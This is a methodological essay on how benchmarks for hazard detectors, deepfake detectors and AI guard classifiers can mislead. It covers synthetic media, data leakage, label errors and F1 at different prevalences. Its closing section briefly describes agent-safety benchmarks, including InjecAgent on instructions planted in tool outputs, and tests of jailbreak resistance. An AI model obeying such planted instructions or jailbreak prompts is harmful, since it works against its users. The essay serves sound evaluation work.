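### How generation changes F1

Generated hazards are often more obvious than real ones. An image generator asked for "a blocked fire exit" may put a large stack of boxes in the middle of a bright picture, whereas a real exit may be half hidden behind a trolley at the edge of the frame. More obvious hazards raise recall and therefore F1. To check for this, a builder can mix real and generated cases and ask people who don't know which is which to rate how obvious each hazard is. If the generated hazards get higher ratings, the two sets differ in case mix. If recall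 also differs between real and generated hazards with the same rating, something other than obviousness is affecting the detector.

However, generated images are not always easier. *What's in Common?* (2025), which tests reasoning across several images, found that synthetic images were generally harder for models than real ones, possibly because of their unusual backgrounds and object sizes. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) found that models agreed less with the reference labels on synthetic street scenes than on photographs, although the ranking of the models was the same. Neither benchmark concerns hazards, but both give reason to measure whether generated images raise or lower scores.

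F1 can also change when generation artefacts correlate with the label. If most hazardous images come from a generator and most safe ones from a camera, a detector trained on data with the same pattern can raise its F1 by recognising the generator's lighting or texture. A detector that has never seen such images may instead misclassify them because of the artefacts and score lower.

The remedy is to make safe scenes with the same generator too. If a detector flags 5% of safe photographs but 40% of safe generated scenes, it is probably reacting to the images' origin. Editing can create the same problem. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) took unsafe images and used an editing model to remove whatever made them unsafe. In the resulting pairs, only the safe images have been edited, so a detector trained on them could learn to treat signs of editing as a sign of safety. Editing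 each unsafe image as well, in a way that leaves it unsafe, would remove this clue.

Quality filters can raise F1 by discarding hard cases. Suppose a benchmark builder generates 500 obvious and 500 subtle hazards, and an automatic check keeps 95% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. The detector from the case-mix example would have a recall of 0.725 on the full set and 0.795 on the 725 cases that remain. The bias is worse if the checking model resembles the detector, because both may miss the same hazards. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026), which describes a synthetic laboratory benchmark, acknowledges that its model-based filter can reject valid but difficult images.

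To measure this effect, people can review a random sample of the rejected cases, and the builder can run the detector on the valid ones. Checks can reject many cases. In Helbling and colleagues' pipeline, an automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and human reviewers rejected 23% of those that passed. The automatic check used simple questions about visible objects, not about whether the image was safe, which reduces the overlap with the detectors' own weaknesses.

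Selection can also make a test harder. Helbling and colleagues tested eight models, and recall was 6 to 11 points lower on the paired images than on the collection that supplied the unsafe images. The unsafe images were unedited, so the pipeline probably selected more of the ones that models tend to miss, perhaps because a small unsafe detail is easier to edit out to make the safe version.

### Real and generated media in TSHA

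In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of household hazards from real and generated media. They generated examples of severe or rare hazards, such as open flames or water near electrical equipment, that would be unsafe, unethical or impractical to stage in a home. The test set has 1,207 images and videos, about two-thirds of them generated.

| Test media | Origin | Items | Questions |
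|---|---|---|---|
| Existing indoor photo collections | Real | 196 | Yes/no and multiple choice |
| Frames from home videos online | Real | 148 | Yes/no and multiple choice |
| Photographs by volunteers | Real | 51 | Yes/no and multiple choice |
| Generated images | Generated | 105 | Yes/no and multiple choice |
| Videos from OpenAI's Sora | Generated | 400 | Open-ended |
| Panoramas from Tencent's Hunyuan | Generated | 307 | Open-ended |

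The yes/no questions ask whether a scene contains any hazard, and the open-ended ones ask the model to describe the hazards. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers. Each model's final score is the average of its open-ended score and its accuracy on the other two formats.

The 22 vision-language models, none newer than 2025, had final scores from 33.4 to 80.8 out of 100. Accuracy on the yes/no questions ranged from 27.3% to 90.6%, and six models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Yu and colleagues report accuracy on these questions but not recall or false-positive rate, so readers can't calculate F1 or tell whether those six models missed hazards or raised false alarms.

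The paper doesn't give separate scores for real and generated media, and they can't be inferred by comparing question formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.3 on the open-ended questions, which used only generated media, and 33.9% on the yes/no questions, where 79% of the images were real. But the two formats also differed in task and grading method.

The published figures do put limits on accuracy for each type of image. The best model on the yes/no questions, InternVL3 8B, answered 453 of 500 correctly. At one extreme, all 47 errors were on real images, and its accuracy was 88% on real images and 100% on generated ones. At the other, all 47 were on generated images, and its accuracy was 100% on real images and 55% on generated ones.

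Two auditors checked the generated media for impossible objects and other defects. They passed 98.5% and 99% of a sample of the generated images, and 97.25% and 99.5% of the Sora videos. This is good evidence that the scenes are plausible, but a plausible hazard can still be much easier to see than a typical real one. Whether a scene is real or generated may also correlate with its label, because Yu and colleagues took many ordinary, hazard-free scenes from the existing photo collections and used generators to supply severe hazards.

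That pattern matters most for models trained on TSHA's training set, which draws on the same four image sources. After such training, the multiple-choice accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 3B rose from 63% to 96%. Its open-ended score rose by 10.4 points when GPT-4o graded the answers, but by only 2.4 points when humans did. The model may have learned about hazards, about the sources and question format, or both. Training it without one source and then testing it on that source would help separate these explanations.

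### Deepfake detectors on circulating material

Research on deepfakes (images, video or audio that AI has made or altered) shows what can happen when detectors move from constructed test sets to material in circulation. Most earlier datasets consisted of fakes that researchers had made with a limited set of techniques. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead consists of items that users of social media or a free checking service flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites.

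Chandra and colleagues mainly measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5. They report that the average AUC of openly available detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the earlier test sets. The audio and image figures match their results table, but the AUC of the three video detectors in it fell by an average of about 41%.

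| Detector | AUC, earlier tests | AUC, new test | F1, earlier tests | F1, new test | False-positive rate, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 31% |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 100% |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 22% |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 99% |

UFD failed on the new images, but an assessor comparing only its old and new F1 scores would have concluded that it had held up well. The detector flagged nearly every new image, real or fake, yet its F1 rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Because 61% of the new images were fake, flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.76.

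AUC may have fallen because the fakes were newer, the languages and settings were more varied, and users tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. Chandra and colleagues estimate that both the real and the fake items are therefore harder than in earlier datasets. They also left out items whose status they could not determine, which probably made the test easier. The results apply best to a service that checks suspicious material, and a detector scanning every upload to a social network would process a different mix of cases.

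Some of the difficulty came from features that constructed datasets often lack. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator. Further training on part of the new collection narrowed the gap to 5.4%. Even audio detectors with this extra training had trouble with background music, which people often add to fakes.

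The best commercial detectors, in their December 2024 versions, did better, with F1 scores of 0.77 for video, 0.87 for audio and 0.83 for images. Automatic detection can therefore work on circulating material, but scores from the older datasets were a poor guide to performance on it.

### Random splits and held-out datasets

Builders of text detectors often pool several datasets, then split the cases at random into training and test sets, so both sets contain cases from every source. If one dataset contains only safe office emails and another contains only hazardous requests, a classifier can label all of these cases correctly by recognising the email format. It would score highly on the test set but would probably miss a hazardous email from elsewhere.

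Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this problem for detectors of malicious messages to language models. He pooled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 messages and trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a message. He tested the classifiers on a random split of the pool, and also by leaving out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out.

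With each of four language models, AUC was almost perfect under random splits (at least 0.996) but fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 when whole datasets were held out. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

A classifier trained to identify which dataset a message came from was right 96.6% of the time. If every dataset contained only malicious or only benign messages, its predictions could be used to label at least 96.6% of messages correctly without detecting harm. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the 17 in his pool were entirely malicious and five were entirely benign.

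Single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap. Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a reasonable mixture of both classes. When he removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so he does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Part of it may exist because the remaining datasets did not cover some kinds of message.

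An average over held-out datasets can also hide large differences. One model's recall was 90.8% on one held-out set of harmful requests and 42.8% on another. An assessor should therefore ask for the result on each held-out dataset, especially the one most like the intended use. Even that result may be too favourable if the datasets were collected in the same way, and it doesn't measure how well the detector works against people who adapt their messages to avoid it.

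Near-duplicates cause a similar but smaller leak. Suppose 30% of the hazardous test cases have a near-copy in the training data. If the detector's recall is 0.98 on those and 0.70 on the rest, the measured recall is 0.784, although recall on new cases is only 0.70.

Video frames are especially likely to be near-duplicates. Yu and colleagues extracted 12,971 frames from 60 home videos and found that 8% to 33% of adjacent frames were near-duplicates, depending on how strictly they defined the term. Chandra and colleagues removed duplicates but kept variants such as different crops of the same video. They trained detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%, so any variants split between the two sets would have inflated the scores.

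The safest approach is to keep everything from one incident, camera, conversation or generation prompt on the same side of the training/test split. TSHA's training and test sets each list 307 panoramas, so an assessor should confirm that the two sets don't overlap. Holding out a whole dataset does not remove copies of its items from other datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of messages had exact duplicates in another dataset. All of these messages were benign, so they could make the false-positive rate look too low but could not affect recall.

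### When generated cases are enough

Generating cases is often the only practical way to cover a long list of hazards. For example, no operator is likely to have enough real messages for every risk category in GuardSet-X. A builder can also generate new cases after a detector's training has finished, so they can't have been in its training data, as real photographs from the internet might have been.

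With generation, testers can also create pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard. If a detector flags a bench with an open solvent bottle beside a hot plate, but does not flag the same bench with the bottle removed, the bottle almost certainly caused the alarm. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) applies the same idea to combinations of an image and a message, changing one while keeping the other fixed.

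Pairs of one safe and one unsafe image can reveal weaknesses that ordinary test sets miss. Helbling and colleagues made 1,510 such pairs. For all eight models, F1 on unsafe images was 3 to 13 points lower on the pairs than on the original collection, calculated from the published precision and recall. The most common error was to label both images in a pair safe. A baseline that flags every image has an F1 of 0.67 on such a set, but it gets zero if a pair counts only when both images are labelled correctly.

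Generated cases are enough to check whether a detector responds to a hazard at all, find weaknesses and narrow a list of candidate detectors. If a detector misses 40 of 100 clearly drawn, plausible blocked exits, a developer has good reason to fix it before looking for real footage. Finding all 100 is weaker evidence that the detector works, because real blocked exits may be harder to see.

A claim about the level of recall at a site needs real cases as well. The builder can use generated cases to cover a wide range of situations, and a smaller sample of real cases, kept out of training, to check the generated ones. If recall is similar on real and generated cases within each hazard category and level of difficulty, the generated results are more credible for hazards with few real examples. The two sets of scores should be published separately, because a pooled F1 would depend on how many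 generated cases the builder made.

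## Labelling the cases

A benchmark needs a reference label for each case. F1 counts every disagreement with that label as a mistake by the detector, even if the label is wrong. Benchmark builders get labels from domain experts, crowd workers, language models, people who check a model's suggestions, or records of what happened afterwards.

### Where labels come from

| Source | Best suited to | Typical errors |
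|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Hazards that take training to recognise | Few opinions per case because of the cost, and blind spots common to the profession |
| Crowd workers | Hazards that most adults recognise, and questions of offence or threat | Missed technical hazards, rushed work |
| Language model | Very large collections | The same mistake on every similar case |
| Model's suggestion, checked by a person | Large collections with clear-cut cases | Acceptance of plausible but wrong suggestions |
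| Observed outcomes | Events that leave a record, such as a gas-sensor reading | Hazards that happened to do no harm |

Expert labellers matter most when a hazard looks harmless. White crystals around the cap of an old ether bottle may be explosive peroxides, but most crowd workers would see only a dirty bottle. Crowd workers are a better choice for judging whether a message is threatening, because the benchmark's builder may want the opinions of many ordinary readers.

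Language models label cheaply, but their answers can change with the wording of the instructions. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for models that judge safety, cites an audit that checked such judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found them substantially less accurate when the type of data changed and the meaning was ambiguous. A builder who relies on a model for labels should therefore have people label a random sample independently. For *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a collection of Bengali social media posts labelled by language models, human annotators labelled 500 posts using the same instructions as the models.

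Outcomes do not depend on anyone's reading of an image, but they are an incomplete record of hazards. A blocked fire exit is a hazard even if no fire starts. The record also becomes misleading once staff act on alarms. If a cleaner mops up a spill and nobody slips, a correct alarm may look like a false one. Outcomes are more useful as a supplement. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* used extra laboratory tests and hospital and death records to settle cases where a rapid test and the standard laboratory test disagreed.

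### What Cohen's kappa measures

Builders often support their labels by reporting how well the annotators agreed. Raw agreement looks impressive when hazards are rare, because two people who label nearly everything safe will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their number of hazard labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 laboratory images.

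| | B: hazard | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hazard | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: safe | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If two annotators each mark 10 of 100 images as hazards and agree on 92 images, chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, so Cohen's kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. If each had marked 50 images as hazards and they still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84. Kappa from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to agreement on a set where hazards are rare.

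A high kappa also does not mean that the labels are correct. Two crowd workers who both label the ether bottle safe agree perfectly. In an example from the US Food and Drug Administration's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, a new test and an older comparison method agree on 211 of 220 patients, which works out to a kappa of 0.87. But the comparison method misses 11 of the 51 patients who have the condition, and the new test misses six of those 11.

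Kappa is still worth measuring because it indicates how noisy the labels are. According to *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, when a test and its reference both depend on unreliable expert readings, the measured recall and specificity are too low. The shortfall depends on prevalence and kappa, so a study can estimate it by having several experts read the same cases.

### Checking a suggested label

Agreement is even weaker evidence when annotators see a proposed label before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, crowd workers assigned themes to 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 vaccination, some unaided and others with labels suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

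The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's averaged 40% when annotators saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the interface presented them. When Schroeder and colleagues counted only labels that all five annotators chose, the overlap was 8% without suggestions and as much as 38% with them.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels people made unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. The score of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people were shown that model's suggestions.

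Annotators also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds unaided, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The task was deliberately subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts may be less easily influenced. An annotator is unlikely to accept "no hazard" as the label for an image of a burning bench. Borderline cases leave more room for influence, and they also separate good detectors from mediocre ones. A builder can limit this influence by having annotators record their own label before seeing the model's suggestion, then give a reason for any change. Keeping both labels also shows how often annotators changed their labels after seeing the suggestion.

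### How wrong labels change F1

Even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort F1 when hazards are rare. Suppose a perfect detector flags every true hazard and nothing else, but 3% of the cases in each class are mislabelled. A true hazard labelled "safe" then counts as a false positive, because the detector flagged it, and a safe case labelled "hazard" counts as a false negative. For a benchmark of 10,000 cases, the counts are as follows.

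| | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True hazards | 5,000 | 200 |
| Truly safe cases | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Hazards with a correct label (TP) | 4,850 | 194 |
| Hazards with the label "safe" (FP) | 150 | 6 |
| Safe cases with the label "hazard" (FN) | 150 | 294 |
| F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 9,700 / 10,000 = 0.97 | 388 / 688 = 0.56 |

At 2% prevalence, the 294 mislabelled safe cases outnumber the 200 true hazards. The detector's measured recall is 194 / 488, or 40%, although it missed nothing. In general, if the true prevalence is π and the error rate in both classes is e, a perfect detector gets

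F1 = 2π(1 − e) / (2π(1 − e) + e).

A builder who expects rare hazards should therefore spend much of the labelling budget on rechecking the "hazard" labels. If this removed all 294 wrong ones, F1 would rise to 388 / 394, or 0.98, even with the six mislabelled hazards left in place.

An assessor who knows the labels' error rates can correct F1 for them. In the 2% example, the labels mark 488 cases as hazardous. If H is the true number of hazards, then 488 = 0.97H + 0.03(10,000 − H), which gives H = 200. The same calculation on the 200 flagged cases shows that all of them are hazards, so the corrected F1 is 1.00. But if the assessor wrongly assumes that 2% of safe cases are mislabelled, instead of 3%, the calculation gives an H of about 303 and a corrected F1 of 0.80.

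Trying a range of error rates for the labels is therefore sensible. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of a stroke detector for head scans, did this when recalculating the detector's recall and specificity. Its researchers had kept only the experts' final consensus, so they couldn't measure how often the experts had disagreed. They assumed that the consensus was correct for 95% to 99% of scans with strokes and 97% to 99.9% of scans without.

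Both corrections assume that errors in the labels are unrelated to the detector's errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that scores can be too high or too low, depending on whether the reference and the test tend to err on the same patients.

### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

Developers who suspect label errors often recheck the cases their detector apparently got wrong. Astroware AI did this for its guard classifier and published the results in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Its reviewers examined 1,420 apparent failures on English benchmarks and judged 731 to be label errors, 648 mistakes by the model and 41 too ambiguous to settle.

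The reviewers judged the label to be wrong in 77% of apparent misses but only 3% of apparent false alarms. They concluded that the benchmarks tend to label harmless prompts as harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". After they corrected the labels, the F1 of the smaller HaloGuard model rose from 0.909 to 0.953 and its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

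*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the corrected figures as "a conservative lower bound". The reviewers left ambiguous cases as errors, and in one of the two rounds they reviewed only 63% of the false alarms and 74% of the misses. The description would be fair if the labels were right wherever they agreed with the model, but the reviewers did not examine those cases.

The FDA advises against discrepant resolution, the practice of rechecking only the cases where a new test and the comparison method disagree. In its example with 220 patients, the two disagree on nine. Using a perfect reference to correct the comparison results for those nine raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%.

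| Compared with | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison method | 40 | 5 | 4 | 0.90 |
| The comparison method, with disagreements corrected | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The patients' true condition | 44 | 1 | 7 | 0.92 |

The original score was slightly too low, and the corrected one is much too high. Each correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the score can only rise or stay the same. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement.

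HaloGuard's corrected score is biased upward for the same reason. If the benchmarks label too many harmless prompts as harmful, some of the prompts that HaloGuard flagged are probably harmless too, and those false alarms are counted as correct detections. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 prompts harmful, and a guard flags 905 of them along with 81 that the benchmark labels harmless, for an F1 of 0.91. Reviewers then find that 64 of the 95 misses were harmless, which raises F1 to 0.94. If 45 of the 905 detections were also harmless prompts, the true F1 is 0.92.

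The reviewers also judged their own company's model, using the company's safety policy. HaloGuard's training data came from the same policy, so the model and the reviewers were likely to agree. When a benchmark labels "Create 20 paraphrases of 'I hate you'" as harmful, the label may reflect a stricter rule on hateful language rather than an error.

A later review by the same developer counted such differences separately. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) classified 3,107 errors that an intermediate model made on benchmarks that included six for chatbot responses. They attributed 66.6% to the model, 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy; some errors had two causes. This review covered a different model and mainly a different task, so it doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that 77% is not a typical rate of label error among misses.

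Benchmark labels can also err towards "safe". *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a competing detector, reports several cases where its model flagged harmful content that human annotators had labelled safe. In one, a chatbot recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. Each developer found label errors whose correction would favour its own detector, as one would expect when checking only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree.

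Reviewing failures is still a good way to find wrong labels and improve a detector, but the results shouldn't replace the original score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, reports the findings of an investigation into the disagreements but leaves the performance figures unchanged.

### A fair audit

A fair audit uses a random sample of all the cases, including those where the label and the detector agree. The auditors should see neither the original label nor the detector's answer. They should also be independent of the developer and follow a policy that the builder fixed before seeing any results. Similarly, the FDA requires diagnostic studies to use a reference standard to determine the true condition in at least some of the agreeing cases, and requires experts who construct a new standard to work independently of the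 test's results.

If hazards are rare, a simple random sample will contain very few of them. The auditors can instead sample separately from four groups, based on whether the case is labelled a hazard and whether the detector flagged it. An organiser mixes the samples before the auditors see them and afterwards weights each group's findings by the group's size.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 cases, of which 200 are labelled hazardous. The detector flags 180 of those, for a recall of 90%, and raises 300 apparent false alarms. The other 9,500 cases are labelled safe and were not flagged. Auditors check 400 of these and find two hazards, which implies about 48 in the whole group. If the remaining labels are right, recall is 180 / 248, or 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the number of hazards in this group is about 13 to 171, so recall could be anywhere from 49% to 85%. Checking more of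 these 9,500 cases would narrow that range, but rechecking every apparent miss and false alarm would not.

### When the labelling model resembles the detector

A benchmark labelled by a model can favour detectors that make the same mistakes as that model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show hazards and the labelling model misses 20 subtle ones. A detector from the same family misses the same 20 and raises no false alarms. Its F1 on the benchmark is 1.00, although its true recall is 80%. A better detector that finds all 100 hazards has an F1 of only 0.89, because the benchmark counts the 20 extra detections as false alarms. The benchmark therefore ranks the two in the wrong order. The same can happen if the detector was trained on the labelling model's labels, or if a similar model filtered the generated images.

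Several papers have measured favouritism in models that grade written answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families, though one small Llama model marked its own answers down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further evidence of same-family preference, including when models grade against a fixed list of criteria. A model may also give high scores to answers from its own family because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each model's scores for its own answers with independent reference judgments.

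A detector outputs only yes or no, so a labelling model's bias toward familiar prose matters less than the errors it shares with the detector. The vaccination experiment gives more direct evidence on shared errors. Llama's average F1 was 0.44 against the unaided human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so it agreed more with a model from another company than with people. Noise in the human labels could explain part of the gap, but the result gives reason to doubt that choosing a labelling model from another family is enough to avoid shared errors.

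This matters for benchmarks that treat agreement between models as proof that a label is correct. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined 32,460 cases from nine safety datasets and had three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic relabel them. All three models agreed on 20,133 cases, and Mo and colleagues accepted those labels. As in discrepant resolution, people reviewed only the cases where there was disagreement, which numbered 12,327. Mo and colleagues describe the benchmark as human-annotated, but about 62% of its labels come from unanimous models.

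Mo and colleagues trained an existing guard, Qwen3Guard-4B, on part of this collection, and its F1 on other cases from the same sources rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The guard may have become better at recognising harm, or it may have learned the three models' labelling tendencies. To find out which, an assessor could have people label a random sample of the unanimous cases blind, then score every detector against both sets of labels. If one detector's F1 falls much more than the others' under the human labels, its original score was probably inflated.

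### When people disagree about harm

Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes, but others reflect different views of what counts as harm. *DICES Dataset* (2023) was designed to record these differences. It contains 990 chatbot conversations with about 70 safety ratings each and another 350 with about 120 each, from a demographically balanced pool of raters. Most benchmarks have far fewer ratings per case, and with only three, a benchmark builder can't easily distinguish a careless annotator from one who holds a minority view.

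*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four datasets to test whether the models agree more with particular groups of annotators. The strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with the annotators was how much they disagreed with one another; their demographics mattered less. A model's label is therefore weak evidence for settling contested cases, even if the model performs well overall.

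The usual solution is to take the majority label. This is simple and produces the yes-or-no labels that F1 requires, but a conversation that 51% of raters consider harmful gets the same label as one that 99% do. With few raters, the label of a contested case also depends largely on which raters happen to be chosen. If 55% of the relevant population would call a message harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it safe about 43% of the time.

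A builder can instead keep the full distribution of ratings and check whether the detector's internal score rises with the share of raters who see harm. Calculating F1 still requires a cut-off for that share, but the operator can then choose it. A service for children might count a conversation as hazardous even if only 20% of raters see harm in it. As with the two hazard lists for chatbots, changing the cut-off can change F1 even though the detector stays the same.

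Under a written policy, annotators judge whether a case breaks a rule rather than whether they find it harmful. *SafePyramid* (2026) takes this approach. It gives guard classifiers a set of rules with each case and has them identify the rules that the case violates. Labelling under a policy suits a laboratory, which already has safety rules and needs a detector that enforces them. It also makes labels easier to dispute, because an auditor can ask which rule a label relies on.

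Annotators still have to interpret written rules. In *CourtGuard*, three annotators labelled responses using a policy from MLCommons, the industry association behind AILuminate, and they did not always agree (kappa 0.786). A detector also has an advantage on such cases if its instructions include the policy used to label them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard had an accuracy of 91.9% on those responses, which *CourtGuard* describes as expected because the model's instructions followed the same MLCommons categories. This result is relevant to an operator who has adopted that policy, but one with different rules would need to relabel the cases, give the detector the new rules and run the test again.

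## Setting the share of hazardous cases

After labelling, the builder decides how many hazardous and how many safe cases the benchmark will contain. Many builders use roughly equal numbers, but at most sites hazards are rare. F1 depends heavily on the share of hazardous cases, so a detector's F1 on a balanced benchmark can be far from its F1 at a site.

### F1 as a function of prevalence

Suppose a test has N cases and a share p of them are hazardous. A detector with recall r and false-positive rate f then produces these counts:

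- TP = prN
- FN = p(1 − r)N
- FP = (1 − p)fN

Putting them into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling N gives

F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f).

Precision is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). The table applies both formulas to a detector that finds 90% of hazards and flags 5% of safe cases.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.2 |
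| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 55 |

The detector distinguishes hazardous cases from safe ones equally well in every row. Its F1 falls because the safe cases, and with them the false alarms, come to outnumber the hazards.

F1 changes little over the range of prevalence that most benchmarks use. Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, plots precision against prevalence at a fixed recall (r) and false-positive rate (f), and defines the "prevalence threshold", √f / (√r + √f), as the point where the curve bends most sharply. For this detector it is 19%. Above that point F1 stays between 0.85 and 0.95, and below it F1 falls towards zero. A developer who compares tests at 20% and 50% prevalence may therefore conclude that prevalence hardly matters, although F1 is much lower at 1%. The threshold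 describes the shape of the curve and does not account for the relative harm of missed hazards and false alarms. A laboratory may, for example, gladly accept five false alarms for every solvent spill it catches.

### What flagging everything scores

A program that flags every case has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1. With r = f = 1, the formula reduces to

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

| Prevalence | F1 of the always-flag baseline |
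|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

If p is the share of hazardous cases, a program that ignores its input and flags a random share q of cases has an expected F1 of about 2pq / (p + q). This is highest when q is 1, so no program that ignores its input can be expected to score higher than one that flags every case.

A real detector can still score below this baseline. Comparing the two formulas shows that it beats always-flag only if

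r > p + (1 − p)f.

At 75% prevalence, for example, a detector that raises no false alarms needs a recall above 75% to beat the baseline's F1 of 0.86. With a recall of 70%, its F1 would be 0.82.

### The R-Judge audit

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this on a published benchmark. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four of these benchmarks, with the official code and scoring, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

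In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads stored records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. The release that Wang and colleagues used has 571 records, of which 301, or 52.7%, are labelled unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690. Of the 21 models that produced enough valid answers, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

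The table shows that similar scores can result from quite different errors. The recall figures, and the F1 figures marked "about", are calculated from the published specificity and balanced accuracy, which is the mean of recall and specificity.

| System | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.702 |
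| GPT-4.1 nano | about 0.39 | 0.79 | about 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 0.84 | 0.86 | about 0.85 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest specificity of all the models but missed almost half of the unsafe records. By the inequality above, it needed a recall of 0.54 to beat the baseline, and its recall was only just high enough. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got almost the same F1 by labeling nearly every record unsafe. An operator could use o3-mini to catch some unsafe runs with few interruptions, but Llama 3.1 8B would stop nearly every run.

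The choice of metric also changed the apparent link between safety and general knowledge. Wang and colleagues gave 20 of the models two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, R-Judge F1 correlated with the two tests at 0.76 and 0.62. Recall correlated at 0.40 and 0.32, and specificity at only 0.16 and 0.07. These results give little sign that more knowledgeable models raise fewer false alarms, although someone looking at F1 alone would conclude that such models are better judges of agent safety. Small samples can also mislead, since specificity had correlated with MMLU at 0.85 among the first nine models.

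The other benchmarks test models acting as agents. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists instructions planted in the output of its tools, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes. Together with R-Judge, they ranked the same 18 models in three different orders. An early comparison of seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02. (The fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, covered only five models.)

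After adjusting for the knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues found no link between the three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. With the same adjustment, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

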